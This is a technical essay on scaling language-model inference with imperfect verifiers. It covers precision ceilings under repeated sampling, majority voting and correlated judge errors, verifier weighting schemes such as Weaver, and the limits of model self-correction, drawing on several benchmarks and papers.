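An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = TPR × p, where TPR is the verifier's true-positive rate. The verifier also accepts wrong answers at its false-positive rate, FPR, so it accepts any given attempt with probability s = a + FPR × (1 − p). The chance that it accepts at least one of N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts. Multiplying the two gives

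S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. For example, if p is 0.2, the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, then a is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, s is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
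| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% |

Making more than ten attempts raises the success rate by at most about three percentage points. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% while keeping ten attempts raises it from 66% to 84%.

With a single attempt, the verifier lowers success from 20% to 18%, because it rejects some correct answers and there is no other attempt to use instead. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind on SWE-Bench Verified, where a software agent fixed 32.5% of issues when it submitted its only attempt, but 25.1% when a model first had to approve the fix.

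The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. With the same verifier, it is 97% if the model succeeds on 80% of attempts, but only 8% if it succeeds on 1%. So on very hard problems, where extra attempts are most tempting, most of the answers that pass the verifier are wrong.

This matters more when a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose a benchmark has 100 of the easy problems and 100 of the hard ones just described, and a system gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. Its expected score is 61 with one attempt per problem and 71 with two, but only 38 with ten. By the second attempt, it has solved most of the easy problems, so further attempts mainly add wrong answers to the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming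 tests, where the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong programs were penalized. They also concluded that when the tests are imperfect, no number of attempts lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

A verifier's false-positive rate measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a more thorough set of tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs, so its precision ceiling can still be higher.

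The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, and near-copies of one answer break that assumption. The formula also implies that a system can stop at the first accepted answer, because a random choice among several accepted answers is no more likely to be correct. In simulations based on programming data, Iyengar found that stopping early achieved about the same success rate with 5–25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

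### Taking the highest-scoring answer

Many verifiers score each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As the number of attempts grows, the returned answer comes from the very top of the score range. The success rate therefore approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct, which can be above or below the precision ceiling for accepted answers.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier gives full marks to 30% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, 6% are correct with full marks and 1.6% are wrong with full marks, so the success rate approaches 79% as the number of attempts grows. If 10% of the wrong answers are persuasive enough to get full marks, it approaches only 43%. More attempts make it more likely that the set includes a persuasive wrong answer.

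Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring answer beat other selection methods on two benchmarks but not on a third. One method combined the scores of many weak verifiers and returned the top answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for methods based on judges' accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from asking a single judge once about each candidate. On SWE-Bench Verified, choosing the fix with the highest score beat every fixed acceptance threshold Iyengar tested when there were at least two attempts.

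A verifier trained for the task can avoid many of the errors that voting makes. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where a model's 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the trained verifier did so 3.1% of the time. A short program can check a Countdown answer exactly, so the verifier's accuracy may not carry over to tasks without such a check.

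### Charging for selection

Comparisons of selection methods often leave out the compute used to choose an answer. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts every call to a model, including calls that judge or criticize an answer. In preliminary tests, a single call to choose among candidates used 14,637 to 61,719 tokens, so a judgment can use as many tokens as another attempt.

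The benchmark has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 tasks on a computer's command line. Yang and colleagues fixed the list before any test runs. Five low-cost models could then attempt the mathematics and programming tasks in up to four ways:

- answer once
- write two answers, with a simple rule choosing between them, for up to twice the token budget
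- write three answers and then judge them in a separate call, for up to four times the budget
- answer, criticize the answer and revise it, also for up to four times the budget

For mathematics problems, the simple rule was to take a vote. For programming problems, it was to keep the program that passed more of the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem. Separate hidden tests determined whether the submitted program was correct.

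In programming, the parallel method that used less compute did better. Generating two answers and using the public examples to choose between them raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points over answering once, and every model still solved all the problems it had solved with a single answer. Generating three answers and having a judge choose among them lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

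The comparison applied each selection rule to the same stored programs for each of 500 cases. In 98 cases, the stored programs included both correct and incorrect ones.

| Method | Correct submissions (of 500) | Correct in the 98 mixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 419 | |
| Three answers, model judge | 376 | 61 |
| Same judge, with a fallback | 437 | 78 |
| Three answers, public examples | 453 | 94 |

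The fallback keeps the first available program when the judge fails to return one. This turns the average loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 without changing the cost. The original method failed in 44 of the 359 cases where every stored program was correct. A measured loss from extra compute can therefore come from poor handling of failed steps, even when the answers are good.

Using the public examples to choose also worked better. At least one program was correct in 457 cases, and this method selected a correct one in 453 of them. It cost 12–49% less, depending on the model, because it needed no judge. Using the judge only to break ties gave 452 correct submissions. The third program also added little, since choosing between the first two gave 448.

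These comparisons used one set of stored answers per problem, and the researchers devised some of the rules after the original runs. Many tasks have no public examples, and the ones here were unusually reliable, since every program that passed the hidden tests had also passed them.

The difference was much smaller in mathematics. Across 292 complete sets of three answers, the judge with a fallback got 186 right and voting got 182. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.1, so the judge may be no better than voting. Under a second grading method, the judge got 194 right and voting got 189. Voting cost 12–21% less.

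In mathematics, too, more failures came from having no correct answer to choose than from choosing the wrong one. None of the answers was correct in 83 of the 292 sets, and the judge chose a wrong answer in 23 of the other 209. The balance between these two kinds of failure differed by model. Qwen3-Next-80B produced a correct answer for 38 of its 60 problems, but its judge chose a correct one for only 30, fewer than the 31 the model solved by answering once.

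On the app and command-line tasks, where an agent often cannot undo its actions, the models compared several plans and carried out one. This lowered average accuracy on the app tasks by more than four points. Much of that loss came from models that failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about the value of comparing good plans.

### Low-cost models against a stronger one

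Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 once on every task, to test whether extra attempts could make a cheap model competitive with it. In mathematics, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a judge choosing among three answers. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, Flash cost less than Opus, at 8.8 cents a problem with a judge or 7.2 cents with a vote, but was still less accurate.

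Flash solved 99 of the 100 programming problems on its first attempt, at 1.3 cents each, so it needed no extra attempts. Opus's official score of 93 understates its ability, because six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a common mathematics library that the grading system lacked. All six passed when the researchers installed it. Opus clearly led on the other tasks, completing 148 of the 160 app tasks and 13 of the 30 command-line tasks. Flash completed at most 82 and 3, whichever method it used.

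The best use of a budget thus depends on the models, the prices and the available checks. Iyengar tested a planner called SPLIT, which estimates success rates and verifier errors from a small set of problems with known answers, then decides which models to use, how many attempts to make and how much to spend on checking. On new problems it came within 0.8 points of the best plan found in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because at small budgets one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost more than the whole budget. SPLIT bought three attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model instead. The data came from older models, so planning for current ones would require new measurements.

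### The theoretical case for verification

Verification can help during training as well as when choosing a final answer. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, models trained with verification make better use of a growing token budget than models trained without it.

The comparison is between two ways of training a model further. In the first, the model learns to copy n correct solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model. In the second, the model makes n attempts of its own, and an annotator marks whether and when each one reaches a correct solution. These marks are used to train a verifier, and the model then learns to produce solutions that the verifier scores highly.

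A solution scores one point for every token left in the budget H after it reaches the correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the answer at token 300 scores about 700 points, and one that never finds it scores none. Setlur and colleagues prove that copying falls short of the best expert by at least H/√n points in the worst case, while their verification method falls short by at most H/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in both bounds.

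If H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point. If both are 40,000, they are 200 points and 1 point. When the training data grow in proportion to the token budget, the gap grows as √H. The points depend on speed as well as correctness, so the gap does not convert directly into a difference in accuracy.

The proof assumes two things about the original model. First, its correct solutions to the same problem vary widely, for example in length, which makes an expert close to that model hard to copy. Second, the model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions that score clearly above its own average, so that training with verification has better solutions to reinforce.

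Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one model to copy a series of failed attempts followed by a correct one, and compared it with a system that used a trained verifier to choose the best of several attempts. The verifier system needed about an eighth as many output tokens for the same accuracy. It also beat s1, the model whose chains of thought researchers had lengthened by inserting "Wait", with the same number of tokens. These token counts exclude the computation the verifier needs to score each answer, which SELF-POT's accounting would include.

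Copying outperformed selection by about two percentage points on problems where the model's solutions were very similar, but selection did better when the solutions were more varied.

The theorem is compatible with the precision ceiling because the ceiling applies to a verifier with fixed error rates, while the theorem's verifier improves as the training data grow. When Setlur and colleagues raised the token budget in an artificial task but kept the training data fixed, the model trained with verification began to fall behind the expert at the largest budgets. They attribute this to the verifier becoming less accurate on longer solutions, which let the model learn to exploit its mistakes. When they increased the training data along with the budget, the advantage over copying kept growing.

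## Whether checking a claim repeatedly makes the verdict more reliable

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how often a system can succeed, however many attempts it makes. Running the verifier several times on each answer and combining the verdicts may help, depending on why it makes mistakes. If a wrong answer passes by chance, the next check will probably catch it, but if the answer is persuasive, it will probably pass again.

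### A random test that improves with every round

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the test checks a claim that multiplying matrices A and B gives the matrix C. Multiplying A and B again would settle the question, but for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Freivalds' test is much cheaper:

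1. Choose a list r of random 0s and 1s, one for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the claim if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix of this size by a list takes only a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but someone claims the last number is 9. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the claim passes. If r is (0, 1), they give (4, 8) and (4, 9), so the test rejects the claim. The test catches the mistake for two of the four possible choices of r, the ones that end in 1.

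Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove in *CSE525*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, that one round misses a wrong product at most half the time. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries differs from the true product. Suppose every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry. That number can still be 0 or 1, and at most one of those values can make the errors in that row cancel out.

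Each round uses new random numbers, so the probability that k rounds all miss a mistake is at most 1/2^k. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million, and they take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. Repeating the test with the same random numbers would only give the same verdict 20 times. The test never rejects a correct product, so a single rejection proves that the product is wrong.

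### Condorcet's jury theorem

A language model acting as a judge sometimes rejects correct answers, so a system cannot treat one rejection as final. It usually takes a majority vote instead. The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied group decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version of his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

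- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no statistical connection with whether the others are.

If both hold and the number of voters is odd, the chance that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

Consider a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. With five independent calls, the majority accepts a false claim if at least three calls do, which happens with probability

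10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

With nine calls the figure is 2.0%, and with 21 it is 0.1%.

People who vote in secret and never talk to each other are not necessarily independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Repeated calls to one model differ only in the random choice of tokens, so repetition can remove only the errors that come from those choices.

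One version of the theorem allows for voters with shared influences. It requires votes to be independent only among cases where the circumstances are the same, which is much more realistic. But it also requires each voter to be right more than half the time in every possible set of circumstances, including those with misleading evidence, and few real groups meet that condition. A model that judges claims would meet it only if it rejected each false claim more than half the time.

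### When the same claims keep fooling the judge

Repeating a check can affect two judges very differently, even if they have the same error rate on a single call. The table compares three judges that each accept 20% of false claims on average. The scattered judge has a 20% chance of accepting any false claim, independently on every call. The stubborn judge always accepts one false claim in ten and accepts each of the others one time in nine. For 30% of false claims, the persuadable judge accepts each one 60% of the time, and it accepts each of the rest about 3% of the time.

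| Calls | Scattered judge | Stubborn judge | Persuadable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Voting lowers the stubborn judge's error rate, but never below 10%, because some claims fool it every time. Voting raises the persuadable judge's error rate. A claim that fools this judge on 60% of single calls will win almost every vote over many calls. As the number of calls grows, the majority ends up accepting all of the 30% of claims that fool the judge more often than not.

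Measuring the correlation between calls would not distinguish these last two judges, because on false claims the errors of two calls have a correlation of 0.44 for the stubborn judge and 0.43 for the persuadable one. To predict the effect of voting, a developer needs to know how many false claims the judge accepts more than half the time.

### When more calls lower precision

Correct answers also go through the vote, and a vote that accepts more wrong answers may still be worthwhile if it accepts enough additional correct ones. Iyengar derives the exact condition. Let T_k be the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones. Compared with one call, k calls lower the precision ceiling, the success rate that repeated attempts approach, if and only if

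F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting over more calls lowers the ceiling when it raises the judge's false acceptance rate by a larger factor than its true acceptance rate. If both rates change by the same factor, the ceiling stays the same, because it depends only on the model's success rate and the ratio between the two acceptance rates.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of attempts are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass a single call to the judge 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a vote over unlimited calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change the true-positive rate, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer passes 60% of the time, voting raises the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises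 from 46% to 53% even though voting accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, which had assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so these votes combined different models as well as repeated calls.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.052) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (a factor of 1.026). Because the rate rose by a larger factor for wrong answers, precision across all answers fell, but only very slightly. Nine calls lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling over all problems stayed at about 72%, and the final success rate changed by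 between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

The condition did not hold on GPQA's science questions. Making nine checking calls per answer cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The final success rate rose by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Even so, nine calls were too many when each call used as much compute as a new attempt. Always making nine fell 3.8 points short of the best way to divide compute between attempts and checks, compared with 2.6 points for always making one.

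The benefit of repeated checking is hard to predict from average error rates. A forecast that used the judges' overall rates on GPQA predicted gains of 3.7 to 10 points, more than twice the actual gains. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which an average doesn't show. When Iyengar instead used the verdicts on individual answers to a sample of questions, the forecasts came within 0.2 points of the actual gains.

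### How alike different models' errors are

Using different models is the obvious way to make errors less correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how well this works with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each pair and treated the most common label as correct.

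If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Five of them would provide 90% of that. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

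The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model, at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were also much weaker evidence than they appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

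Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about the answers. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. In a separate test, the judges chose the better of two responses, and the right answer did not depend on how people read a sentence. There they were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

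Kohli tried to make the judges more independent. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and adding more randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Having the models reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between models from different developers (about 0.39). The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli also cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

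*SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing models from different developers. It checked product labels for online shops with 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, together they clearly outperformed every individual judge.

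A verifier can also make correlated errors on different answers to the same question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied simple programs that compare a model's final answer with the known one. These programs can reject a correct answer because of how it is written, and running them again gives the same verdict. Across eight answers to the same question, their errors had a correlation of 0.53, which made eight verdicts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, though part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question. The correlation was close to zero for answers that only included a unit and much higher for those with square roots or intervals. Generating more answers may therefore not avoid a verifier's mistake if the model writes them all in the same form.

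### Weighting verifiers by estimated accuracy

An ordinary vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Weaver, which gives more weight to better verifiers. It needs very few questions with known answers, because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another.

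A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three judges make independent errors and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two judges have accuracies a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

One can calculate three judges' accuracies from how often each pair agrees, without knowing which answers were right, because the three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, the only solution in which the judges do better than guessing is accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%.

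Bayes' theorem then gives each judge a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 for these three. The best judge outweighs the other two combined, so the system accepts an answer if the best judge accepts it, even when the other two reject it.

Weaver does this with up to 33 verifiers and allows each one's accuracy to differ between right and wrong answers. Some verifiers are language models prompted as judges, and others are reward models, which are trained to score responses. Weaver first converts all their scores to accept or reject and discards the least useful verifiers. It estimates the share of responses that are correct from a small sample, typically five to ten questions with known answers.

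In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, at least one response was correct for 91.9% of the questions.

| Method of choosing | Average success |
|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Model checks its own responses | 66.9% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
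| Majority vote among responses | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |

Adding verifiers helped more than collecting extra scores from the same ones. Increasing the number of verifiers from one to 15 raised success by up to 8.5 points over the best single verifier, but each addition helped less than the last. The researchers attribute this to verifiers making the same mistakes on hard questions. With all 33 verifiers, assessing 100 responses to a question takes up to 3,300 scores. To reduce this computation, the researchers trained a small model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance.

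Weighting improved results far more in Weaver than in Kohli's experiment, where giving more weight to the more accurate judges added only 0.2 points. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so weighting them could change little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points on the same task, which left much more room for improvement.

Weaver also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether an answer is correct. Correlated errors can badly distort its accuracy estimates. Suppose, in the simplified case, that one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are copies of each other that are right 60% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the good judge 58% of the time. The three equations then imply that the copies are perfect and the good judge is right only 58% of the time.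 With many different verifiers, the distortion should be smaller, but it still favours groups that share mistakes.

Results from other data suggest caution. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% success for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions. In Iyengar's comparison of selection methods, Weaver reached only about 43% on GPQA, but that comparison used a larger set of questions and an older Llama model.

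### Making checks less alike

Averaging more scores from one verifier mainly makes its verdicts more stable. *FUSE* (2026) shows that the number of calls doesn't change the average score for correct answers or for wrong ones. With enough calls, a judge that varies at random will give the same answer the same score every time. This explains an earlier finding that using five calls to a strong verifier usually leads to no better choices than using one. The argument applies to averaged scores, but a majority vote can still change the error rate, as it does for the scattered and persuadable judges.

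Using different methods can make checks less alike, even when the same model does them all. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that models commonly missed errors in proofs in two ways. They repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, or they filled a gap with their own argument without noticing that the proof lacked one.

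The researchers then had a coding agent search for prompts that would avoid these failures. The model looks for counterexamples to each lemma under one prompt. Under another, it repairs the proof and then rejects it if it needed repairs, which makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, found the real error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs with the strictest of the 12 prompts, and in 137 with at least one of them. It also rejected many correct proofs under these prompts, as many as 37%, so rejecting a proof whenever it fails under any one prompt would be too strict.

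A second search produced the final system's grading prompts. The system runs one general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and it accepts a proof if at least eight of these 12 calls accept it. Naik and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than that of the best single prompt.

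The system also did better than running the best single prompt 12 times, even though the researchers chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold after seeing the results. One long prompt combining all the instructions did no better than an ordinary prompt. Part of the advantage may come from the quality of the prompts rather than their variety, since the agent tuned them on proofs with known grades. But the gains carried over to other models and to two sets of proofs the agent had not used.

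Kohli's rewordings had no such effect, probably because each still required the same judgement. Looking for a counterexample requires different work from reading a proof line by line, so the two checks are less likely to miss the same error.

Combining different models can also stop serious mistakes. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI agents tried to solve an open mathematical problem, and verifiers based on different models reviewed their attempts. In three of 12 cases, the Gemini verifier approved a false solution, once calling it "mathematically rigorous, complete", but the GPT verifier rejected it. With only the Gemini verifier, the system would have announced three false solutions. However, no other verifier approved anything in the 12 cases, so a verifier that rejected every proof would have blocked the same mistakes.

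*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges chosen for low dependence on one another with five that shared a source of error. The first group reached 80% balanced accuracy and the second reached 72%, with about the same number of calls. This is weak evidence because much of the work uses artificial data and the measures of dependence conflict. Judges from different model families had the smallest overlap in their errors but the highest correlation.

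A system can also require every judge to accept an answer instead of taking a majority. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated this rule with verifiers that each had a blind spot, a set of wrong answers they could not detect. Going from one verifier to four cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 76% to 40%, and the final error rate from 25% to 14%. The simulation placed the blind spots independently, and real models with overlapping blind spots would gain less. Requiring unanimity also makes a system reject more correct answers. If four independent judges each accept 90% of correct answers, all four accept only 66% of them. This loss may matter more when a system has only one answer to assess than when it can make more attempts.

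Judges can also make the same mistakes because they have the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence undermines Condorcet's independence condition in courtrooms and many expert panels. If the evidence is misleading, even careful jurors are likely to reach the same wrong verdict, and adding more jurors does not help. Similarly, ten models that read the same summary of a clinical trial cannot tell that someone copied a figure incorrectly, but a single model with the original data could find the mistake.

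## Whether a model can check its own work

When a model checks its own answer, it uses the same weights that produced it and usually has no new evidence, so it may repeat its mistake. The check can still help if judging a finished answer is easier than producing one, or if checking requires different work from the first attempt. Developers try to make the work different by dividing the system into parts and controlling what information each part receives.

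### How a system divides the work

A self-checking system usually calls one model several times with different instructions. A proposer writes an answer, a critic describes possible faults, a judge accepts or rejects the answer, and a reviser writes a new version. One call often acts as both critic and judge.

Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns, and the proposer's program crashes when no road connects them. The proposer receives only the task. The judge receives the task and the program, but usually not the reasoning behind the program. If the judge detects the crash, the reviser receives the task, the program and the judge's explanation, and can repair the fault. If the judge misses the fault, the system submits the faulty program. If the judge reports a nonexistent fault in a correct program, the reviser may break it.

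A judge that reads the proposer's reasoning can test each step, but it may be led into the same mistake. If the judge instead solves the problem afresh without seeing the answer, the answer cannot mislead it, but the judge loses any advantage that checking has over solving.

### Early tests without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest version of this design in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to the review. It received no outside feedback on whether the answer was right.

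Accuracy fell for nearly every model and test when models reviewed their own answers. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school word problems at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's sample had only 200 problems, so it lost just 13 correct answers over two rounds. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after review, and rewording the review instructions did not reverse the result.

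Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same method because they used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-4 never revised a correct solution, and its score rose to 97.5%.

They found two other problems with earlier comparisons. Some had ignored how much computation each method used. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem and produced nine responses in total, accuracy was 83.0%, but a simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Other comparisons had put useful instructions only in the request for a revision. On a task of writing text that includes given words, moving those instructions into the original request raised the first score to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

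### The arithmetic of revision

Revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of first answers that are correct, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after revision is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, p(1 − d), plus the share that were wrong and became right, (1 − p)r. Subtracting the original accuracy, p, gives the formula.

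Suppose revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (r = 0.2) and spoils 10% of its right ones (d = 0.1). If the model starts at 60% accuracy, revision corrects 8% of all answers and spoils 6%, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. If it starts at 90%, revision corrects 2% and spoils 9%, so accuracy falls by seven points. Accuracy stays the same when the starting accuracy p equals r/(r + d), which is about 67% here.

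If the two rates stay the same, more rounds bring accuracy closer to the 67% limit. A model that starts at 90% falls to 83%, then 78%, and one that starts at 60% rises to 62%, then 63%.

The rates r and d depend on both the judge and the reviser. If the judge rejects 40% of wrong answers and the reviser corrects half of those, r is 0.2. If the judge also rejects 20% of right answers and the reviser makes half of those wrong, d is 0.1. Using known answers to decide when to stop sets d to zero, so revision cannot lower accuracy. When GPT-4 revised its answers to the word problems without using known answers, it had little to gain, since only 4.5% of its first answers were wrong. Its accuracy fell four points in one round, so it must have changed at least 4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

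### Leniency towards a model's own mistakes

A judge that shares the proposer's blind spots will miss the errors they cause. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answer in a fresh context containing the image, the question and the answer. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. With such a judge, only 29% of the wrong answers would reach the reviser, so r could not exceed 0.29 even if the reviser fixed every one it received.

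A model that accepts almost every answer would also accept most of its own wrong ones, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. They collected 122,364 judgments and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's mistakes were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 89% of comparable errors of its own.

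Part of this is that models generally prefer their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own correct answers. On average, the preference was seven percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones, but three of the six models showed no clear difference between the two.

Hiding the answer did not solve the problem. When a model retried a question it had answered wrongly, without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time and corrected only about 8% of the errors. Five rounds of revising with feedback from such a judge also lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%.

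Jin and colleagues did better by changing what each part sees. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks the answers that the judge has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. A separate call compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as which lung contains a shadow.
2. Another call sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
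3. A last call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The system withdraws its acceptance if this is not the original answer.

In one comparison, this method cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. The reported averages imply that it also cut the share of correct answers accepted, from about 84% to 62%. In the five-round test, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so the method prevented the damage but did not improve accuracy.

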